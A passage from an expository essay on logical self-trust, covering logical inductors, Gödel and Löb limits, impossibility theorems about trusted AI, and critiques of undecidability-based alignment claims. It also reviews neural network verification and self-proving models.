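Suppose the inductor gives a sentence a probability of 20 per cent today. Its probability today, conditional on the inductor later giving it more than 95 per cent, should be at least about 95 per cent. This rough version overstates the theorem if the inductor's probability for such a rise tends to 0, because both sides of the exact inequality then tend to 0 and the inequality holds whatever the conditional probability is.

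The gradual cutoff is necessary because complete trust would be a mistake. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false. On that assumption, the inductor should therefore give φₙ a probability near 0 today, even though it will give φₙ at least 50 per cent on day f(n). But if the assumption is only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, today's probability is about one half, which agrees with the later price.

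Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust. The inequality describes the inductor's expectations and allows an error, whereas a reflection statement □P → P allows none. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues also doesn't give PA any new reflection statements. They prove it about the inductor from outside, assuming that the underlying theory is consistent.

### Con(PA) and its finite versions

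Consider a logical inductor over PA. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Con(PA, m) be the sentence "no proof of ⊥ in PA has m symbols or fewer". If PA is consistent, then

Prₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n grows

but

0 < Pr∞(Con(PA)) < 1

The first result follows because prices can approach $1 before proofs are found. As noted earlier, PA proves each sentence Con(PA, f(n)). The proof may be impractically long, but the sentence is short because it can contain a definition of f instead of the value f(n). A trader could therefore profit repeatedly if the price did not tend to $1.

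This method doesn't work for Con(PA), because PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. A different trader keeps the price away from 0. It starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share of Con(PA) when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It can never lose more than $1. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 if Con(PA) is true, which the published theorems never rule out. The trader would then exploit the market. Another trader can do the same with ¬Con(PA), so the price of Con(PA) can't tend to $1 either.

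The two results are compatible because Pr∞ spreads its probability over every complete, consistent extension of PA, including those that contain ¬Con(PA). Like PA + ¬Con(PA), those extensions also contain Con(PA, m) for each ordinary number m, so ruling out proofs of a contradiction at one finite length after another is never evidence against them.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both become certain of every general claim after seeing enough instances and have coherent limiting probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove a related limit in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*: arithmetic can't define any probability function that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. If it could, "has probability 1" would define truth for arithmetic, contrary to Tarski's theorem. When they base probabilities on provability instead, arithmetic can define suitable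 functions, but no program can compute them. Pr∞ is such a function, and the inductor's daily prices approach it.

The first result also holds for theories other than PA. For example, an inductor over PA comes to trust ZFC up to any computable proof length, if ZFC is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unimpressive by itself, since a program that treated every theory as consistent until refuted would do as well. More impressively, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the n-th theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the contradictions take far longer to find. For a single inconsistent theory, such as Quine's ML, this guarantees only that the inductor will eventually distrust it.

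The self-trust theorem concerns the probability an inductor assigns to a sentence on some later day, not its limiting probability. PA can't prove that an ordinary inductor's probabilities converge, because the proof assumes that PA is consistent. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* avoids this problem by changing the deductive process so that it outputs the same theorems as before if PA is consistent, and switches to an arbitrary consistent set of sentences if not. PA can then prove that the probabilities converge whether or not PA is consistent, and the inductor's present probability for a sentence approaches its expectation of the limiting probability.

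### Conclusions that a reasoner can withdraw

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes another kind of reasoner, a *heuristic estimator*, which is a program that takes a sentence and a set of arguments and returns a probability that the sentence is true. Unlike a proof, an argument can lose its force when another argument is added. The main kind of argument presumes that two facts are independent unless there is reason to think they are related.

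For example, a number near N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, and so infinitely many overall. The same argument gives infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the estimator has to abandon a conclusion it gave probability 1. For twin primes, the known corrections only raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

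Such an estimator might be able to trust itself without Löb's theorem applying. As shown earlier, a theory is inconsistent if it proves the reflection statement for a false claim that a certain program never halts. An estimator could instead treat "my estimate for this claim is high" as one argument for the claim, and withdraw its conclusion when shown a run in which the program halts. This works only if the estimator can also withdraw its trust in itself. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to respect proofs whatever other arguments it receives, so Löb's theorem would apply again if the reflection statement were *proved*.

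In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expected that a valid new argument would sometimes make an estimate worse, so an estimator can't assume that each later estimate improves on the last. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues returned to self-trust in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), arguing that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. At a minimum, it should estimate the difference between a quantity and its estimate of that quantity as 0. They explored several ways to make this precise, but finding an estimator that behaves as it should in general remains an open problem.

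### How little an outsider learns

The theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee anything about prices on any particular day. If we set every price to 0 on day 23 and change nothing else, the result is still a logical inductor. There is also no general way to compute how long a theorem's price will take to approach a dollar. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day by which its price would be above 99 cents, or as close to a dollar as we like, provided the sentence is a theorem. We could then use that program to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

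Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that helps researchers understand practical methods. The algorithm doesn't choose actions or which questions to work on next, so it is not by itself a design for an agent that approves its successors.

Even if the algorithm ran perfectly, an outsider would have no independent reason to believe its conclusions. Given a logical inductor over PA, we can replace the probability of each sentence with its conditional probability given ¬Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor over PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory is consistent, so the self-trust theorem holds for the new inductor too. Yet the probability it assigns to the false sentence ¬Con(PA) tends to 1. For any computable f, it also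 becomes ever more confident as n grows that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols.

An inconsistent theory is worse still, because every computable sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor for it. Once its deductive process has produced a contradiction, no assignment of true and false to sentences fits the theorems produced so far, so no trader's holdings have any possible value and no trader can exploit the market. Someone who doubts the theory therefore can't settle the doubt by learning that its inductor meets the definition. They could compare the inductor's past prices with answers they have checked themselves, which is also how researchers measure the calibration of language models.

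## An AI system assumed never to make a false claim

Someone who has checked many of an AI system's answers and found no mistakes may start to assume it never makes any. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that if this assumption is correct, there are problems that a person can provably solve and the system can't. Their proof adapts Gödel's argument and Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 draw much broader conclusions from the same classical results, and several of those conclusions don't follow.

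### Three properties that no system can combine

Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that receives problems of some kind, such as "does this program halt on every input?", and either answers or says "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is *safe* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain on any problem.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. They may base this on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be wrong.
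- It is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem states that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the version published at the FORC conference in 2026, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", and makes trust relative to a particular group of people. The new terms are better because the definition of safety rules out only false answers, so a system that answered "don't know" to every question would count as safe.

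### A program that does the opposite

Suppose an AI system, A, always gives one of three answers, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Let Z be a program that contains A's code and works as follows.

1. Run A on the question "Does Z halt?"
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

| A's answer | What Z does | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
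| "halts" | Loops forever | No |
| "does not halt" | Stops | No |
| "don't know" | Stops | A has made no claim |

An accurate A therefore has to say "don't know". A person who trusts A can prove that Z halts:

1. A gives one of the three answers.
2. If A answered "halts", Z would loop and the answer would be false. A is accurate, so it does not give this answer.
3. After either of the other answers, Z stops.
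4. Z therefore halts.

Only line 2 uses the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, it may answer "halts", and Z will then run forever. Someone who trusted A by mistake could offer the same four lines as a proof of a false conclusion.

A more general program works even if A gives random answers or sometimes never answers. It takes as input a program P and a record T of a run of A. It checks whether T is a possible run of A that ends by declaring that P halts on every input. If so, it runs P on the inputs P and T and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, this program runs P only when P always halts, so it always halts too. But suppose some run of A declared that this program always halts. Given its own code and the record of that run, the program would start a copy of itself on the same inputs, which would start another copy, and so on forever.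 The declaration would be false, so an accurate A can never make it.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each step of a computation as a move, so a plan that reaches the goal "halted" exists exactly when the program halts. They also give a finite version, which they apply to finding paths in a graph. For any number of steps n, a program runs A to determine whether the program will still be running after n steps. It stops if A outputs "yes" and otherwise loops. A quick "yes" would be false, so A has to abstain or compute for nearly n steps. A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove that the program will still be running after n steps, and the proof is equally short for every n.

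Similar programs exist for other properties of behaviour, such as never entering a harmful state. Each program queries A about whether the program itself has the property and, if A's output is yes, violates the property.

### The person's extra premise

The person doesn't need to trust A to learn that the simple program Z halts. A always answers, so anyone can run Z and watch it stop. A can't settle the question this way, because Z waits for A's answer before stopping. The general program has infinitely many possible inputs, so test runs can't show that it always halts. To conclude that it does, the person has to assume that A is accurate.

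Without that premise, the person can prove only that if A is accurate, the program always halts. A could prove this conditional statement too, and asserting it would not make it false. A second AI system, B, that assumes A is accurate can drop the condition and solve the problem as the person did. If A assumed its own accuracy, it would conclude that the program always halts, give that answer and be wrong. A theory that takes its own reflection statements as axioms fails in a similar way. A corresponds to PA, while the person and B correspond to R(1), which adds reflection for PA.

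Panigrahy and Sharan correctly argue that if developers extended A to solve the problem, the extended system would have a different problem that it could not solve. The same applies to B. But the problem differs from system to system, and the proof gives no single problem that every system fails to solve.

People also fail this test. A program could ask a careful mathematician, Alice, whether it will halt and then do the opposite of what she says. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't say that the program will halt. A colleague or AI system that trusts her can prove that it will, so Alice is not a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

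They don't claim that people reason better than AI systems in general, and they point out that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of other problems. Their theorem is correct for their definitions, but the gap it shows is between a reasoner and anyone else, person or machine, who can rely on that reasoner's accuracy.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that the human mind is not a machine. A machine that proves arithmetical statements corresponds to a formal system, and if that system is consistent, the machine can't prove its Gödel sentence. On his account, a person can see that the sentence is true. Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, which a person can again see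 to be true.

The standard rebuttal is that the person knows the Gödel sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent. The system can also prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, as PA does for its own. A person may have good reasons to believe PA is consistent. But if the human mind is itself a consistent formal system of this kind, by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared.

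Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement. This doesn't rule out an inconsistency that nobody has noticed, as Lucas later acknowledged. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the formal system behind a mind might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley had already applied the argument to Lucas himself in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and other people can assert it, but he can't, so he is in the same position as Alice.

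The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his later version, which supposes that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out if I am F. The contradiction is meant to show that I am not F. It could equally show that I don't know that I am sound, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect if I were a consistent formal system.

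Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from this argument. Their definition of trust includes the premise that Lucas had trouble justifying, that the machine makes no mistakes. This makes the theorem rigorous but limits the conclusion to people who hold that premise, and a machine could hold it too. They do not compare people with every possible AI system, and their proof doesn't require anyone to know that their own reasoning is sound.

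### Answers given with some probability

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that may sometimes be wrong. They call A *calibrated* if, whenever A has a probability p above 0 of answering "halts" when asked about a program, the program's chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for the answer "does not halt". Programs may use randomness, so a program can have, say, a 60 per cent chance of halting.

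Their program runs A on itself repeatedly to find out whether p is above or below one half. It loops if it decides that p is above one half and stops if it decides that p is below.

| Chance p that A answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No, it would have to be above 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, because the comparison probably never ends | No, it would have to be at least 0.25 |
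| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No, it would have to be below 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Possibly, since A never answers "halts" |

A calibrated system that always finishes its runs therefore never answers "halts", although the program has at least a 99 per cent chance of halting. The theorem also states that the system always abstains, but the proof doesn't establish this. Under the definition, the system could still answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, because that is within 0.25 of the true probability.

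This kind of calibration is much stricter than the usual one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. This is an average over many forecasts, so one bad forecast hardly affects it. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about every program, including one written to defeat it. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a system that is well calibrated on average.

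### A limit on all systems and a limit on one

Many impossibility arguments about AI start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed results of this and other kinds and found that some were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

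In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues applied Rice's reasoning to superintelligent AI. Given any program X, one can write a second program that runs X and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when X halts, so a perfect safety checker could also decide which programs halt, which no algorithm can do. Alfonseca and his colleagues concluded that nobody could ensure that a superintelligent system is safe.

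*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential-risk research centre CSER, points out that developers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs in its work, but CSER replies that engineers could build the machine so that it doesn't.

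Undecidability only limits methods that must work for infinitely many cases. For any single program, one of two procedures, "print *safe*" or "print *unsafe*", gives the right answer, although we may not know which. To show that nobody can certify a particular system, one would have to show that a particular theory contains no proof of the system's safety. One such system is a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and deletes a file if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never deletes the file, but ZFC can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. Someone who accepts a stronger theory can prove it easily. Developers can also avoid writing such programs.

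In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations that people have already proved aligned, meaning that their outputs meet a given standard. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but a program can list an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining these operations. They also want every system to be certain to halt. The method rejects many systems that are in fact aligned, which Rice's theorem allows. Whether the systems it accepts would be useful enough in practice remains an open question.

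### Complexity and compliance with a policy

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) applies Gödel's theorem to the filters that decide which prompts a language model accepts. It aims to show that no filter can robustly enforce a policy. A filter that rejected every prompt would never let a bad one through, so such a limit can hold only for filters that must also accept good prompts.

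Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, took up Vassilev's idea. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan lets x record an AI system's input, its output and the policy that the output should follow, and lets P(x) mean that the output complies. The theorem states that for any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, there is a limit beyond which T never proves a statement of the form

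P(x) and K(x) > n

Gregory Chaitin published the proof in 1974. Suppose T proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could search through T's proofs until it found one, and output the x that the statement mentions. The program only has to contain T's axioms and the number n, so for large n it is far shorter than n characters. But then K(x) is less than n, and T has proved something false.

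Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant output above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns proofs that x is complex as well as compliant. Suppose the policy requires only that the output begin with 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of those outputs are complex. T can prove that any one of them complies from its first digit. T can't prove that very complex outputs are complex, but a safety check only requires a proof that they comply.

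Some policies have compliant cases that T can't certify. For example, the policy might be that the output must be a program that never halts. No program can list all the compliant cases, but a program can list all those that T proves compliant, so T must miss some. This is ordinary incompleteness, and the argument doesn't use the complexity of the output. Hasan sensibly recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, but if the stated conclusion were true, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in T.

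### Certifying that one is an AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Whether an agent is an AGI in this sense depends only on its behaviour. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent within the budget, whether it is an AGI and, as a corollary, that no agent can contain such an algorithm.

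Majumdar's use of Rice's theorem has a gap. The theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. Its proof takes an arbitrary program X and builds a new one that first runs X to the end. An agent built this way would exceed its budget whenever X ran too long, so it would not be one of the agents Majumdar considers. If the set of tasks is finite and every agent has a fixed time limit, we can check an agent by running it on every task. An undecidability result for infinite sets of tasks would need a different proof.

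Even if the theorem holds, Majumdar goes too far in inferring that an agent can't certify that it is an AGI, and that plans for self-improvement which rely on such certificates are "ill-posed". The corollary rules out only a procedure that is right about *all* agents. An agent certifying itself needs to be right about only one, and an agent building a successor can choose a design it can verify. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, because it accepts only rewrites whose value it can prove. Löb's theorem does create a difficulty for an agent whose successor reasons in the same theory, but that difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

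Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a similar claim about prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions eventually fail. Ganguly sketches an argument that an agent can't determine in general how long its own predictions will stay accurate, partly because a consistent reasoner can't prove its own consistency. But an agent doesn't need to prove its consistency to estimate its errors in a particular case. If an error of one thousandth doubles at every step, it will exceed 1 at the tenth step, and the agent can calculate this itself.

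*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. A system that can run any program can be made to run one whose outcome is hard to predict, but it can also behave quite predictably, as an ordinary computer does when it adds a column of figures.

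### Systems that keep changing

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), the broadest of these papers, combines several known theorems to cover systems that don't change. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect safety checker for all programs. Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out an algorithm that lists every logical statement true in all finite structures, and hence a general method for certifying safety on all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search settles the question for one fixed finite structure, although in the worst case it would take far too long. The theorems therefore limit universal checkers but don't show that any particular machine is impossible to certify.

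The main new theorem is about self-modification. A fixed rule Φ turns each program into its next version. The theorem assumes that:

- the behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the present one;
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe;
- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof is correct and applies Rice's theorem to this property.

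An algorithm can certify lasting safety for some systems whose behaviour never stops changing, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that this is possible only once the behaviour has stopped changing. Call a program safe if it answers every input. Let Φ update a program according to its answer to the input 0. If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all the program's answers. Otherwise the next version never answers anything. This rule meets all three assumptions, so no algorithm can decide in general which programs keep their status. But if the first program answers 0 to every input, its later versions answer 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

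A system with general intelligence would be much harder to analyse than this one, but the theorem doesn't show that analysing it would be impossible. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system is a more realistic case. It can replace most of its own code, and a proof shows that every version it accepts is safe. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AGI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. This argument applies the same theorem at each level, so it shows only that no method can certify every possible supervisor.

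Another theorem concerns checkers that test only a finite sample of a system's behaviour at each stage. If such a checker approves every system that behaves well on the sample, one can construct a series of unsafe systems that it always approves, because they misbehave only on inputs outside the sample. This is a correct and useful warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof for con-leche does. Gumbau Mezquita nonetheless claims that every checker that finishes in finite time must be limited to a finite sample of behaviour.

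The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its main claims. It acknowledges that no theorem about all systems can settle the empirical question of whether a particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe without its verifier detecting it.

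## A trained language model that vouches for itself

A popular argument holds that no language model can certify itself, because a language model is a system and no system can prove its own consistency. If the argument works, we don't need to test whether an AI model can vouch for itself. Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem* (2005) answers many similar arguments, which apply the incompleteness theorems to theology, postmodern theory or the human mind. Zach's review describes the book as a discussion of which informal consequences people can draw from the theorems and, in particular, which they can't. To evaluate the argument about AI, we have to compare what Gödel's second theorem assumes with what a trained language model does.

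### Checking the assumptions

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate how likely each possible next word or word fragment is after a given text. To produce an answer, the program picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Gödel's theorem is about theories, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* defines as sets of sentences that contain everything that logically follows from their members. The obvious candidate for a language model's theory is the set of sentences it affirms, but that set isn't well defined, because the model may affirm a sentence in one run and deny it in the next, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Including every sentence that the model has some chance of affirming would give a set that contains every sentence, because plain random sampling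 gives every token a probability above zero.

We can remove the randomness by asking the model "Is this sentence true?" about each sentence of arithmetic, always in the same words, and taking whichever of "yes" and "no" is more likely. Let S be the set of sentences that get a "yes", ignoring the limit that real models place on input length. S is a definite set, and a program can list it by running the model on one sentence after another.

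S is still not the kind of theory that Gödel's theorem covers, and it can't be one however good the model is. Running the model always settles whether a sentence belongs to S. But no program can settle this for a consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, by a well-known relative of Gödel's first theorem. So if S includes the axioms of Robinson arithmetic and does not contain every sentence, the model must answer "no" to some sentence that follows from sentences to which it answers "yes".

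A contradiction also has more limited consequences in a model than in a theory. One contradiction in PA would make every sentence provable, but a model that answers "yes" to both P and not-P can still answer "no" to 0 = 1. Its contradictory answers show that it makes mistakes, but they don't show how often it makes them.

The model also lacks anything that works like a provability predicate. Suppose we read □P as "the model answers yes to P". The first derivability condition would then require the model to answer "yes" to "You answer yes to P" whenever it answers "yes" to P. To meet this condition, it would have to predict its own calculation correctly in every case, and its training doesn't guarantee that it can. It would also have to affirm that its "yes" answers obey the rule "from P and P → Q, infer Q", when they may well not obey it. The proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't work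 without these conditions.

Even if the theorem did apply, it would be about consistency, which is different from reliability. A model that moved every historical date forward by ten years might never contradict itself, yet all its dates would be wrong. Another model might get 999 answers in 1,000 right and contradict itself now and then. "Reliable" means something like "right at least 99 per cent of the time on the kinds of question its users ask". People test this statistical claim about the model's behaviour by comparing its answers with the facts.

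### Does claiming to be reliable count against a model?

A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, provided it meets the theorem's other assumptions, but a model that claims to be reliable need not be unreliable. Adding a rule that makes a model answer "yes" to "Are you reliable?" leaves its accuracy on all other questions unchanged, whether that was 50 per cent or 99.9 per cent. In a theory, a few lines of deduction lead from a proof of Con(T) to a contradiction, whereas no such chain leads from the model's "yes" to errors in its other answers.

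A much narrower version of the inference is correct. Let T(S) be the theory whose axioms are the sentences in S and whose theorems are everything that follows from them. If S includes enough of PA's axioms, T(S) meets all the assumptions of Gödel's theorem except perhaps consistency. Con(T(S)) is a sentence of arithmetic, though an extremely long one because it has to describe the model's weights. If the model answers "yes" to this sentence, T(S) proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, so some of the model's "yes" answers contradict one another.

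We learn very little from this about the model's reliability. S contains infinitely many sentences if we ignore limits on length, and the contradiction may involve only sentences that nobody will ever ask about, so the model could still be right about everything people do ask. Answering "no" to Con(T(S)) wouldn't make the model's other answers consistent.

### A model that works in a formal system

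On AI Stack Exchange, adamconkey argues that consistency in the logician's sense has no obvious bearing on the limits of AI, since most people are intelligent without having heard of it. This is a fair point about a model's ordinary answers, but it doesn't extend to models that write formal proofs.

Suppose a company accepts a statement from its model only if the model also supplies a proof that passes Lean's checkers. If the checkers work correctly, everything the company accepts is a theorem of Lean, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply in full. More training cannot remove the limits described earlier on what Lean can prove about itself.

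These limits come from Lean, and a human mathematician who has to use Lean faces them too. The model can get past them as people do, by working in a stronger theory or by stating an assumption openly, as Claude did in its proof about con-leche. It can also write in plain English that Lean is consistent, which is probably true, but writing it doesn't prove it.

### Proofs about particular networks

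Gödel's theorem does not rule out proofs of claims about a particular network, such as the claim that no input of exactly ten fragments makes it begin its answer with the word "yes". If the network always picks the most likely fragment, a program could check this claim by trying every input, and PA can prove the claim if it is true. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments there are 10⁵⁰ such inputs, so the check would take far too long.

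Verification tools avoid trying inputs one at a time by calculating what the network can output for a whole range of inputs. Many networks consist mainly of units that add up their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this function ReLU. Take a tiny network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5.

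1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose.
2. Split the range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the term ReLU(−x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1.
3. If x is between −1 and 0, the term ReLU(x) is 0, so the sum is again at most 1.
4. So f(x) is at most 1 on the whole range, which proves the claim.

This short proof covers infinitely many inputs. A network with n such units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, so the splitting always ends, but it can take far too long.

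*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest for these tools. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, leaving about 6 per cent unsettled.

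Most of the properties are narrow. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, appeared in only 18 problems, all about whether small changes to the pixels of an image could change its label. Language models are a type of network called a transformer, and the contest's purely transformer-based benchmark used image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The team that proposed them kept them small and simplified their design because transformers are hard to verify. Even on unaltered images, the classifiers were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

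The benchmark closest to a chatbot covers two tasks, recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and recognising requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 weights uses to sort the sentence into one of two classes. Each problem in the benchmark takes variations of a sentence and the smallest box that contains all their number lists. A tool has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new phrasing may fall outside the box.

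Proofs take a lot of computing time even for modest networks. In one test on six image classifiers, the verification tool α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66.0 per cent of the images that no change within a set limit would make the label wrong. Some tools can handle larger networks statistically, but their guarantees then hold only with a certain probability.

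Verification tools can also be wrong. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955 incorrect or unsupported results, partly because of a last-minute bug, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on it. But a false report that a property holds can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports some properties as proved after sampling and searching for the network's extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, yet the contest recorded only two errors for the tool. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope that the contest will eventually require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

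Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so the network's output in a borderline case can depend on the software and hardware that run it. A certificate therefore relies on the verification tool, assumptions about rounding and, as with a statement in Lean, people having chosen the right property to prove.

### Models that prove single answers

Someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know whether that one answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to prove each answer to a *verifier*, a fixed program that people write and analyse in advance. The verifier may put several questions to the model before accepting or rejecting its answer. It must have two properties:

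- *Soundness*: for every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most s, however clever or powerful the model is.
- *Completeness*: an ideal model could always convince the verifier of the right answer.

A model is *β-self-proving* if, on questions from a given source, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. Its answer is then correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Soundness holds for each question, but β is an average over many questions.

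Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the largest whole number that divides both. To prove this, the model supplies two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which

84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and also checks that 6 divides 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 6. No common divisor can be larger than 6, so the answer is right. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so s is 0 in this case.

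Amit and colleagues trained small models with 6.3 million weights and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples of valid proofs, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

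Training with rewards works only if the model already convinces the verifier some of the time, since otherwise it gets no reward to learn from. It was also slow, taking millions of rounds. Showing the model some intermediate steps of the calculation was much more efficient, and the model learned to prove answers that needed more steps than its training examples showed.

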